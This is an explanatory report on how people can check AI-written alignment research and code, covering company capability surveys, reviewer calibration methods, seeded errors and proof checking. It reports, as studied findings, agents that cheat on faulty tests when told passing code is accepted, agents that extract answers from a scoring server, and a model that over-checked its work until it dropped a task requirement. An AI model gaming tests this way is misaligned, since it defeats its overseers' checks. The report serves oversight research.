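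Judging an AI's alignment research is easier than it may sound, because the research only has to match that of the best human experts, and people already evaluate work at that level. Companies that want AI to cure diseases or write business strategies also need ways to judge work that has no simple score. This gives them good commercial reasons to develop such methods, though Carlsmith worries that the methods may come too late. Alignment researchers also disagree about which of their field's existing work is good, so it's unclear whose standards an AI's work would have to meet.

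In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026), Bowkis and colleagues respond to plans like Carlsmith's. They accept that AI can break a difficult judgement into smaller ones, but expect some of those to remain difficult. For example, a reviewer might still have to decide how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals about a much larger one. Combining the smaller judgements is also hard. When two AI systems debate a logical argument, a judge can reject the conclusion after finding one bad step. But a safety assessment combines many uncertain pieces of evidence that may share the same mistake, and existing debate methods don't handle that well.

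They raise a similar objection to relying on easier tasks. Developers could train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it learns to design a good one. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the training may teach the model the wrong thing, and the developers couldn't notice without some other way to recognise a good test.

Kirgis and colleagues' experiment gives some support to both sides. Its AI reviewers found many of the experts' objections but listed the serious ones among many minor ones. Current AI seems better at finding flaws than at judging how much they matter, and Bowkis and colleagues expect that judgment to remain difficult. They object to existing methods but propose experiments to develop better ones, so they don't rule out that Carlsmith's plan could work.

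### A survey of 16 employees

AI companies already use staff impressions as evidence about safety, although the best-documented case concerns a model's capabilities, not whether an alignment result is sound. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The company feared that a model that could automate research could shift the balance of power between countries or, if it had dangerous goals, use new technology to pursue them.

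Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was far from able to replace its researchers, but the company's tests could no longer establish that. The model reached or nearly reached the maximum score on most tasks in one internal set of research tasks. On another set it scored 0.613, when a score below 0.6 would have led Anthropic to rule out that it matched an entry-level researcher. So Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical employees about whether better tools could, within three months, enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none of them thought this more likely than not.

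METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company arrived at that result. Five of the 16 had initially chosen an option other than the lowest. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model after reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question as Anthropic meant it. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that the company had counted this missing answer as a no.

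The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If the other 15 employees had all thought the chance was 40%, which is not very low, the published result would have been the same. METR considered this a significant problem and recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance".

METR had smaller objections to the survey's framing and follow-up. Anthropic told respondents in the introduction that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached ASL-4, a higher level in its safety policy. In the table with the key question, it asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so answers could change only toward lower risk. METR saw summaries of those conversations and found no sign of strong pressure.

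Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who didn't expect the model to be dangerous either, but saw a clear potential for groupthink and social pressure in such a survey.

METR also doubted that employees could answer accurately, citing its own trial of programmers. Even perfect answers would not have covered every risk, because AI could greatly speed up research without replacing anybody. If agents ran all the experiments while people chose the direction, progress might still become dangerously fast.

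Yet METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 supported this, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated an important scientific field. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. As far as anyone can tell, the survey didn't lead Anthropic to a wrong decision, but it supported the conclusion only weakly. Other evidence supported it much better, and Anthropic may not have such evidence the next time it has to decide.

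### The dispute over a fourfold gain

In April, Anthropic asked 18 employees about Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the employees, as had happened before, but this time it didn't follow up.

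Anthropic also surveyed its technical staff about their productivity. The geometric mean of their answers was that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. In the company's February report, the median answer for Opus 4.6 was twice as productive. Anthropic took the new figure seriously but estimated that the overall pace of AI progress had less than doubled, partly because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. A doubling of that pace caused by AI is one of the thresholds in its safety policy. Anthropic thought that reaching it through productivity gains alone would take gains about ten times as large as those it was seeing.

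*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, questions both numbers. The fourfold figure could mean several things, since a gain on the tasks people do now is different from a gain in value. The post proposes a stricter definition, under which the uplift is four if the company would be equally happy to give up AI in exchange for all its technical staff doing everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. On that definition, the post's best guess is about 1.55, with low confidence.

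The post estimates the effect on AI progress with a model that amounts to

P = (2/3) × L^0.55 + 1/3

where L is how many times faster the staff work and P is how many times faster AI progresses. The exponent is below 1 because faster researchers don't get more computing power for their experiments. The final third is progress from larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. If L is 4, P is about 1.75. If L is 1.55, P is about 1.18.

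Anthropic and Redwood therefore agree that a fourfold uplift would less than double the pace of progress, but they disagree about how close it would come. In Redwood's model, a doubling takes an uplift of about 5.3. Anthropic's estimate implies that it takes about 40, which in Redwood's model would make progress more than five times as fast. Redwood also considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. With 0.7, a fourfold uplift is enough for a doubling, and with 0.3 it takes about 21. So if staff really were four times as productive, whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold could depend on the exponent.

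Redwood's estimate of 1.55 is an informed impression, and nobody in this dispute had a measured speedup. The post does add that Anthropic employees who have thought carefully about the question seem to favour estimates closer to 1.5 than to 4. It asks AI companies to publish the exact survey questions and to consult people who understand the different meanings of uplift, or to let an outside organisation run the surveys.

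In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, Anthropic employees made several claims that it had independently produced a major research contribution. Each time, the company followed up and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. These checks corrected employees who had overrated the model's research, but Anthropic mainly looked into claims of success, so it would have been less likely to discover contributions that people had underrated.

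In July, Anthropic again concluded that its model, this time Claude Opus 5, hadn't crossed the threshold, mainly because staff had used it extensively and it didn't seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. Anthropic also cited the trend in its models' capabilities and some internal measures of how much AI was speeding up its research, which it only partly publishes, for competitive reasons. It interpreted these measures as showing a meaningful speedup, but not that AI had caused a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. Impressions from daily work are probably better than answers to a short questionnaire, since people see the model fail at real tasks, but outsiders have little way to check those impressions. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the trust that oversees Anthropic could have requested an outside review but hadn't done so when the company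 published its next risk report in August.

### Which mistakes would be dangerous

Overrating AI is more dangerous in a review of alignment research than in a staff survey. An employee who overestimates a model's abilities in a survey may cause a false alarm and delay a release, whereas underestimating them may help the company overlook a real danger. When the same employee reviews an AI-written argument that the next model is safe, the dangerous mistake is trusting the AI too much.

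METR's doubts about Anthropic's survey are less damaging than they first appear. The programmers in METR's trial overestimated how much AI helped them. If Anthropic's staff did the same, Opus 4.6 was even less capable than they thought, and the company had stronger grounds for its conclusion than the survey suggested. But the survey's wording and follow-up could have led staff to understate the model's abilities, so it is unclear whether their answers were too high or too low overall.

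The direction of the error may also change as models improve. People in the timed trials seemed to give moderately optimistic estimates whatever the true effect was. Staff who do the same will overestimate the speedup from a weak model and underestimate it from a very strong one, when an underestimate would matter most. Teaching people to distrust their own sense of the speedup could make that underestimate worse, even if it also made them better reviewers.

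### How accepted errors add up

Even a fairly good reviewer can leave a large chance of error in a conclusion that depends on several results. Suppose AI agents produce 100 results, of which 20 are flawed. Reviewers catch 60% of the flawed ones and reject none of the sound ones. They then accept 80 sound results and 8 flawed ones, so about 9% of what they accept is flawed. If a conclusion needs five of the accepted results to be sound, and the flaws are independent, the chance that all five are sound is

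(80/88)^5 ≈ 0.62

or 62%. The figures are invented, but a 60% catch rate isn't especially gloomy. The evaluators whom Wen, Zhong and colleagues paid to judge answers about stories caught between 53% and 59% of the wrong ones before the disputed training, and only 30% to 35% afterwards. At 30%, the chance that all five results are sound falls to 45%.

| Flawed results caught | Sound results rejected | Results accepted | Flawed share of accepted results | Chance that five are all sound |
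|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100 | 20% | 33% |
| 60% | None | 88 | 9% | 62% |
| 60% | 25% | 68 | 12% | 53% |
| 90% | None | 82 | 2% | 88% |
| 90% | 50% | 42 | 5% | 78% |

If reviewers reject a quarter of the sound results without catching any more of the flawed ones, they waste sound work, and the same eight flawed results make up a larger share of what is left. A very strict reviewer who catches 90% of the flaws but rejects half of the sound results does improve the odds, from 62% to 78%, but loses 40 sound results.

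The effect of assuming that flaws are independent depends on how the conclusion uses the results. If the flaws always occurred together, the chance that all five results are sound would be 91% instead of 62%, so assuming independence is too pessimistic for a conclusion that needs every result.

A safety assessment may also cite five results, any one of which would be enough to support its conclusion. The conclusion then loses its support only if all five are flawed. If the flaws are independent, the chance of that is (8/88)^5, or about 1 in 160,000. But if all five would fail if a shared assumption were wrong, and that assumption has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance is at least 1 in 50. Someone who overlooked the shared assumption would be far too confident, even with accurate error rates for each result.

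Bowkis and colleagues give an example in which ten papers each provide evidence that the next model isn't scheming, but all ten assume the same theory of how such models behave. Agents with the same training may make the same mistakes, and human reviewers may share the biases that let those mistakes through. Researchers could instead base the assessment on a few key papers, which would simplify the connections between them. But if an agent chooses the papers, the assessment depends on its judgement about which ones matter.

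The calculation is somewhat pessimistic, because not every flaw changes a conclusion and researchers who depend heavily on five results will usually examine those five more carefully than the rest.

### The cost of rejecting good work

A laboratory could reduce the danger of overtrust by using very little AI-written alignment research, but that may be dangerous too, which is Carlsmith's main reason for automating the work. Human researchers are slow and scarce, and they may run out of time if AI greatly speeds up the development of more powerful systems while people do nearly all the safety work by hand. A reviewer who rejects a sound method for detecting deception might leave a model's deception undetected, just as one who accepts a flawed method might.

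Correct work can look wrong even when experts write the solutions it is checked against. In Chandra and colleagues' test, some of GPT-6 Astra's answers seemed wrong at first only because the physicists' own solutions contained mistakes.

Too much checking can also stop useful work from getting finished. Anthropic gave its models 24 hours and a budget of $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would attach to one target but not to a nearly identical one. Claude Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Claude Opus 5 tried twice and got caught up in checking its own work. In one attempt, it dropped the requirement to avoid the similar protein and produced 17 designs. In the other, it produced none. These three runs by AI models don't show how often human reviewers check too much, but a cautious laboratory could fail in the same way.

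Alignment researchers are better placed than most of the people in the experiments to avoid both mistakes. They know that models can be persuasive and wrong, many of them study this, and much of their work can be tested. When Anthropic investigated its employees' early claims about Mythos Preview, it found that the model's contributions were real but smaller than people had thought. It could establish this because it could reconstruct who had done what, which is much harder for an argument that nobody can test.

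## Checks on the researcher's own judgement

A team can investigate surprising claims one at a time, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. It can also test its own judgement routinely, as airports test their baggage screeners. The evidence for routine tests comes from other professions and laboratory experiments, so using them in alignment research is still mostly a proposal.

| Check | Main cost | What people have tested | What is only proposed |
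|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast log | Thorough checks of a random sample of outputs | Feedback combined with payment, on reasoning puzzles | Logs kept by research teams |
| Randomised tasks | Doing about half the tasks without AI | Trials with programmers | Small trials that teams run on themselves |
| Seeded errors | Making realistic errors and removing them afterwards | Routine use in airports; experiments with planted errors | Routine use in reviews of AI-written research |
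| Answering before seeing the AI's answer | Extra time on each task | Experiments with the public and with doctors, with mixed results | Use on research questions |
| Regular practice without AI | Slower work during practice | One experiment on learning; observational studies of pilots | Practice rules for people who review AI output |

### Forecast logs

Before checking an AI output, a researcher writes down the probability that it is sound. After checking it, they write down whether it was. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, is the average squared gap between the two:

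B = [(p₁ − o₁)² + … + (p_N − o_N)²] ÷ N

Here p is the stated probability, o is 1 if the output was sound and 0 if it was flawed, and N is the number of outputs. Lower scores are better. Perfect predictions score 0, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Carol each reviewed ten AI results, seven of which were sound. Ann gave every result a 90% chance of being sound, so her Brier score is (7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²) ÷ 10 = 0.25, where lower is better. She would have scored the same by saying 50% each time. Ben said 70% each time and scores 0.21. Carol gave the sound results 95% and the flawed ones 60%, and scores 0.11. Her score is much better because the Brier score depends on discrimination (telling sound results from flawed ones) as well as calibration.

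The score also depends on how often the AI's output is good. If only one result in ten were flawed, a reviewer who said 90% every time would score 0.09 without being able to tell good output from bad. It is therefore better to compare reviewers on the same outputs, or to compare each reviewer's score with what they would get by always stating the AI's average success rate. Ben's score equals that baseline, so his forecasts were no more accurate than stating the average every time.

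A log needs a fair number of entries, because chance can make a well-calibrated person look overconfident in a short one. If a perfectly calibrated person is 90% confident that each of twenty outputs is sound, there is about a 13% chance that at least four are flawed. With fifty outputs, the chance that at least ten are flawed, the same proportion, is about 2.5%.

Writing down a forecast takes seconds, so most of the work is in checking it. Researchers tend to check the outputs they doubt, but a log of those would leave out the ones they accept at a glance. They need to pick some outputs at random and check them thoroughly, which is feasible for code and data analysis. For a conceptual argument, researchers could instead forecast whether a colleague will find a serious flaw within a week, but that tests only how well they can predict the colleague.

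Shaw and Nave's experiment is the closest thing to a test of such logs. In it, payment and immediate feedback made people reject faulty advice about twice as often. A research log would give slower feedback and probably no payment. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a similar record for whole companies. For a random sample of AI outputs, each company would note who or what reviewed each output, what defects it had, and whether they were found during review or later. Defects found later are especially useful because they show what reviewers missed. The paper rates the proposal's feasibility as low to moderate, partly because people and AI often write an output together.

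Researchers can log working times as well, since written records of unaided work would guard against misremembering it.

### Randomised tasks

To measure their own speedup, a researcher can list tasks in advance and toss a coin to decide which ones to do with AI, as METR had programmers do. The trouble is that tasks differ so much in length. The number of tasks needed in each condition is roughly

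n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ d²

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of task times and d is the logarithm of the change to be detected. The two constants give a 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a change that is really there.

Suppose σ is 0.8, so that a task one standard deviation above typical takes a bit over twice as long as a typical one. To detect a 20% increase in time, d is log 1.2, or 0.18, and n is about 300 in each group. (A 20% decrease takes about 200, because it is a bigger change on the log scale.) At two hours each, the 600 tasks would fill 30 working weeks, and the tools would have changed before the experiment ended.

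Ten people could do the same number of tasks in three weeks, but they would learn the team's average speedup and little about each person's own. Adjusting for people's forecasts of task length also reduces the number of tasks needed. If the forecasts correlate at 0.6 with the actual times on the log scale, the unexplained spread falls to 0.64 and the number of tasks to about 190 per condition. That spread is close to what Lijo reports for METR's first trial.

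Large effects take far fewer tasks to detect. About 21 tasks per condition are enough if AI halves the time they take, and about ten if it makes people three times as fast. So someone who believes they work three times as fast with AI could test that in a couple of weeks, at least for tasks they would have done anyway.

The trial only works if people stick to the coin toss. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports that in a pilot for an experiment on learning to code, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In a second pilot with stricter warnings, about 25% still did. If AI helps with a quarter of the supposedly unaided tasks, the measured effect shrinks by about a quarter, and the team needs nearly 80% more tasks to detect it as reliably. The people in these pilots were online workers, and colleagues who want to know the answer may be more disciplined.

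A team should also agree beforehand on what counts as finished. Some programmers in METR's second trial said that having AI available changed the quality of their code, or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote. When that happens, the measured speedup partly reflects differences in what they produced.

### Seeded errors

A forecast log can reveal a reviewer's false acceptance rate only if someone later finds the flaws the reviewer missed. Seeded errors avoid this problem because a colleague plants known mistakes in some of the outputs and counts how many the reviewer passes. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes measuring oversight inside AI companies by the share of seeded flaws that escape review.

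Reviewers' own impressions are a poor guide to whether they have caught the defects in an AI's work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault.

Airports routinely seed errors to test their baggage screeners. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener spots it. Real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who miss too many false threats to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

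The false threats aren't always convincing. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images from one airport. The screeners considered about a third of them unrealistic. Some showed a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. The problem affected 65% of the images with a threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a threat inside a bag. Staff at the airport had caught 88% of the false threats, but Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that this rate probably overstates how well screeners would detect real ones. The catch rate is still useful for comparing screeners, since those who catch more false threats also do better on a certification test.

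Planted errors in research could be too obvious in the same way. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a set of 100 errors for testing AI reviewers, ten in each of ten papers. Some of the subtler errors are missing text. In one paper, the missing sentence explained how the researchers had calculated their main outcome. Such gaps resemble the omissions in AI agents' write-ups, so they would also suit tests of human reviewers. Small changes can work too. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which investigators shifted 30% of an AI's mammogram ratings by one category without telling the six radiologists who used them.

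A team could also reuse real mistakes that it discovered late. These would be realistic but would leave out the kinds of mistake that the team has never caught. People are worse at spotting things that rarely occur, so a reviewer who sees seeded errors every day may catch a larger share of them than of real errors that turn up once a month.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of how many errors a reviewer catches. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 seeded errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 36% to 81%. Across that range, the chance that all five results are sound could be anywhere from 48% to 79% in the earlier example, where a fifth of the results were flawed and a conclusion needed five sound ones. Catching 60 of 100 errors would narrow the interval for the catch rate to about 50% to 70%.

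A reviewer can catch every seeded error by rejecting everything, so the team also has to count false alarms. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, suggest analysing both with signal detection theory, whose usual measure of discrimination is

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound outputs rejected)

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors and rejects 10% of sound outputs has a d′ of about 1.5. So does one who catches 80% and rejects 25%. The second reviewer is quicker to object, but no better at telling good work from bad. To use this measure, the team must look into each objection to an unseeded output, in case the reviewer has found a natural flaw.

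A measured catch rate also helps a team decide how much to check. In a test that Lijo ran on an AI reviewer, a full check took 27 minutes and an escaped error wasted 10 hours. Full checks caught every seeded error, so checking everything was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error (27 ÷ 600 minutes). For a reviewer who catches only 60% of errors, the threshold rises to 7.5%. An escaped error in an argument that a dangerous model is safe would do far more harm, so even a very low error rate would justify a full check.

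Where the team plants the errors also matters. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them. Planting errors among the agents' transcripts would test both the monitors and the readers, while giving errors directly to the readers would test only the readers.

A planted bug is a real bug until someone removes it, unlike an airport's false bomb, which exists only on a screen. A cautious team would plant errors only in copies that other people and agents can't build on, and give the list of errors and the clean originals to someone other than the reviewer. It would reveal the errors as soon as the review ended and then use only the original, with corrections for any real errors found. Reviewers should know that the team plants errors, but not where. These suggested precautions still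 need to be tested in research.

### Answering before the AI does

Changing the order of work might stop people from accepting errors. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested "cognitive forcing" designs, which push people to think before they accept an answer. They asked 199 people to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. With ordinary designs, people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. With the forcing designs, they had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

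When the AI was wrong, people chose the ingredient it suggested 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% with the forcing ones. They chose the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary designs and 27% with the forcing ones. People without AI got 49% right on the same pictures, so the forcing designs prevented less than half of the drop in accuracy.

Across all the pictures, however, accuracy was almost the same, at 56% with the ordinary designs and 57% with the forcing ones. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the pictures, these figures imply that people's accuracy on the pictures it got right fell from about 72% to 67%. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) likewise notes that the forcing designs made people rely less on correct suggestions.

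People found the forcing designs more complex and were slightly less keen to use them, though the difference in keenness could be due to chance. Those who liked a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a team that chooses tools by how pleasant they are may choose badly. On the full task, which included choosing a good replacement, forcing clearly helped only people who enjoy hard thinking, which probably includes most researchers.

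Buçinca and colleagues found no clear difference between the three forcing designs, so their experiment doesn't specifically support answering first. Studies of medical diagnosis have tested answering first more directly. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, doctors who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice were more accurate, better calibrated and better at telling good advice from bad than those who saw it from the start. But in *Who Goes First?*, a study of 19 veterinary radiologists, those who answered first agreed with the AI less often whether it was right or wrong, perhaps because they had become attached to their own answers.

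*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear benefit from having doctors answer before they saw the AI's answer. The 70 doctors scored 75% without AI, 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, and the difference between the last two could be chance. The AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors did with it, so there was little room for independent thinking to help. The AI also seemed to be influenced by the doctors' answers, although it was told to analyse each case independently first. A researcher who wants an independent second opinion from an AI should therefore ask for it without revealing their own.

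Later tests of forcing have also had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis list it among the methods that have improved reliance on AI, whereas showing people the AI's uncertainty had no effect. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and none of the three forcing designs tested reduced bias.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested cognitive forcing on longer work. They had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Some had to identify an assumption behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step failed, some did both, and the rest only clicked "Proceed". Asking about assumptions produced the least overreliance, but the difference was clear only against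 asking about failed steps, not against clicking "Proceed". After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group was less accurate than the "Proceed" group. Participants thought the question about failed steps was more helpful.

Answering first also takes time. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) found that people with enough time wrote the best essays when they worked alone before using AI, while people under time pressure did best with AI from the start. Researchers can't write a whole paper before reading the AI's version, but they could spend ten minutes noting what result they expect and which flaw would most worry them. Nobody seems to have tested whether that is enough.

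### Keeping the skill to check

None of these checks helps much if the reviewer can't recognise a mistake. Shen and Tamkin tested whether using AI stops people from learning the skills they need to recognise mistakes. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none had used before. Half had an assistant running GPT-4o, which could write the full solution if asked. Anthropic, which ran the study, describes the participants as mostly junior, though more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

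Participants who had used the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz taken without AI immediately afterwards, while the others averaged 67%, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The gap was widest on questions about finding and explaining bugs, which is the skill a reviewer of AI code most needs. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that could be chance. Participants without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably why they learned more. The AI users found the task easier but said they had learned less, so they seem to have noticed at least part of the difference in learning.

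Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. The four who had it write everything averaged 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65% and took less than three minutes longer. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may just have been more curious.

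The experiment measured how people learn something new, so it doesn't show that experienced researchers lose skills they already have. Gan and Gan cite some evidence that experts can lose skills. After several clinics introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies, doctors' detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. That study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' effort may explain the drop instead.

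Gan and Gan also argue that better tools can make the problem worse, because an organisation with a reliable automated checker has less reason to pay for practice. In a numerical illustration, an organisation with a very good checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works and 21.5% when it first fails. With a weaker checker, detection falls from 86.8% to 75.0%. The figures come from assumptions about costs and forgetting, not from data.

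Some professions require practice for this reason. US airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. Nuclear reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter, or complete 40 hours under supervision before they resume. Among 126 airline pilots, how much they had flown recently predicted their skill at a manual landing approach better than their total experience did, which suggests that even experienced pilots need regular practice.

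A laboratory could similarly have its reviewers spend a day a month checking outputs without AI, including some with seeded errors. This would take about 5% of their working time, and the sessions would show whether their skills were slipping. Gan and Gan point out that training that starts only after a checker fails comes too late for the decisions people make in the meantime.

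## Checks on AI-generated arguments, code and experiments

Even a practiced reviewer can't find every error by reading. Tests, reruns and proof checkers can catch some of the errors the reviewer misses, without relying on anyone's impression of the output. But each catches only certain errors, and conceptual arguments, which are the hardest to judge by reading, also have the weakest checks.

### Code

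Automatic tests are the easiest check to run. A test runs the program on some input and compares the result with the right answer, so it catches mistakes that affect the inputs somebody thought to try. To measure how much tests miss, METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project, to review 296 AI-written changes without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The changes came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks graded by automatic tests.

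METR estimates that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. This estimate is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had already merged, so METR would count a 34% acceptance rate for an AI's changes as 50%. They rejected some changes for style, but others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the problem.

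The newest model METR tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the agents had one attempt each, with no chance to respond to comments. Current agents would probably do better. But METR found weak evidence that maintainers' acceptance rate was rising about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores.

Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI points out that a test written for a particular change may fail other valid solutions to the same problem. This seems to have been rare in METR's data, where maintainers found it in 1 of the 27 tasks they checked.

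An agent that can see the tests may write code just to pass them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass, and told them not to cheat. When the instructions didn't mention how the work would be accepted, 4 of 68 agents cheated. When Vaid added one sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 did. A team can hide some tests from the agent, which takes little effort and should expose code that works only on the visible ones.

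Independent rewriting catches misread formulas and similar slips. A second programmer or a different model writes the most important calculation from the same description, without seeing the first version, and the team compares the results. If they differ, at least one is wrong. Writing that part twice takes little effort when AI does it. But both versions will contain any mistake in the description. For example, if the description says to name a file "scheming_test.py", both programs will use that name, which reveals the test to the model being tested.

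An expert can notice that the description itself is wrong. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) reports that a lot of the AI-written code submitted to Apache DataFusion, an open-source project, is still "correct" but solves the wrong problem or treats a symptom and not its cause. The project had about 300 changes awaiting a decision in the summer and 500 by mid-October, and one account submitted 12 in under three hours. Lamb says that submitting a change now takes much less effort than reviewing one. A research team with the same problem could reserve expert review for code that can change a conclusion, such as code that scores answers or excludes data.

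### Experiments

Correct code can still produce a wrong result if the agent chooses the analysis after seeing the data. Suppose a method has no effect, and an agent tries 20 independent comparisons that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the team commits to one comparison in a written plan beforehand, the chance is 5%. Writing the plan takes an hour or two, and the agent can still explore the data as long as the team labels exploratory results in the write-up. The plan doesn't help if it specifies a bad comparison.

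Testing on held-out data, which the agent never sees, reveals which methods did well by luck or by fitting particular questions. If an agent tries ten equally good methods, one will look best by chance, as with Fable 5's repeated training runs. On new questions, that method will probably not do better than the others.

The agent must not have indirect access to the held-out questions either. Wen and colleagues' agents extracted correct answers from the scoring server, so it is safer for a person to run the finished method on the held-out data once. The main drawback is that this leaves less data for developing the method. Some held-out questions should also differ in kind from the development questions, because questions of the same kind won't expose a shortcut that works on all of them.

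Rerunning the analysis from the raw data catches numbers that an agent invented or copied wrongly. Spot checks find widespread invention much more easily than a single false number. If 5 of a paper's 20 results are false, rerunning three at random finds at least one of them 60% of the time. If only one is false, the chance is 15%, so it makes sense to rerun the results that the conclusion depends on first. The rerun should start from the raw data because the agent may have dropped inconvenient cases while cleaning it. Rerunning the same code will still repeat any bug in it.

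The check that takes the most work is to have someone else rebuild the experiment from the written method, without knowing what result to expect. This can reveal bugs, lucky runs and steps missing from the write-up. Hiding the result matters because people tend to look hard for mistakes when a number surprises them and to stop looking when it matches what they expected. The result should also be hidden from an AI replicator, since the AI in Everett and colleagues' experiment seemed to be influenced by the doctors' answers. The number of errors this check would catch in AI-run research is unknown, and the case for it rests mostly on reasoning like this.

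### Proofs

Lean is a programming language in which people can write a theorem and its proof so that a computer can check every step. Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain in *Lean* that a small trusted program called the kernel does the checking, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof. If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, unless the kernel has a bug. Lean's developers have had to fix at least one such bug.

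*Checking large AI generated projects* (Rute, 2025) lists the usual tests for a large AI-generated proof. The proof has to compile, use only Lean's three standard axioms and pass a separate checker. The limit on axioms matters because an AI that can't prove a step could add it as an axiom.

These tests usually need few resources, but not always. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, describes a mathematician's attempt to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The mathematician's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. Writing formal proofs has become much easier. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their results.

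The kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Fermat's Last Theorem is that, for positive whole numbers, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. Xena gives a version in Lean that looks right but is false because it allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. Mistakes that make a theorem too easy are more dangerous. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* gives an example that is meant to state that primes above 2 are odd, but it assumes that the number is both prime and equal to 4. No such number exists, so the theorem is vacuously true and Lean accepts the proof.

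A person therefore has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that this takes far less work than checking a proof, but also that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof. For some theorems, the comparison still takes a lot of work. The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom recently proved in Lean, relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions that an AI wrote. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, which are part of that classification. The author thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system could prove it, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

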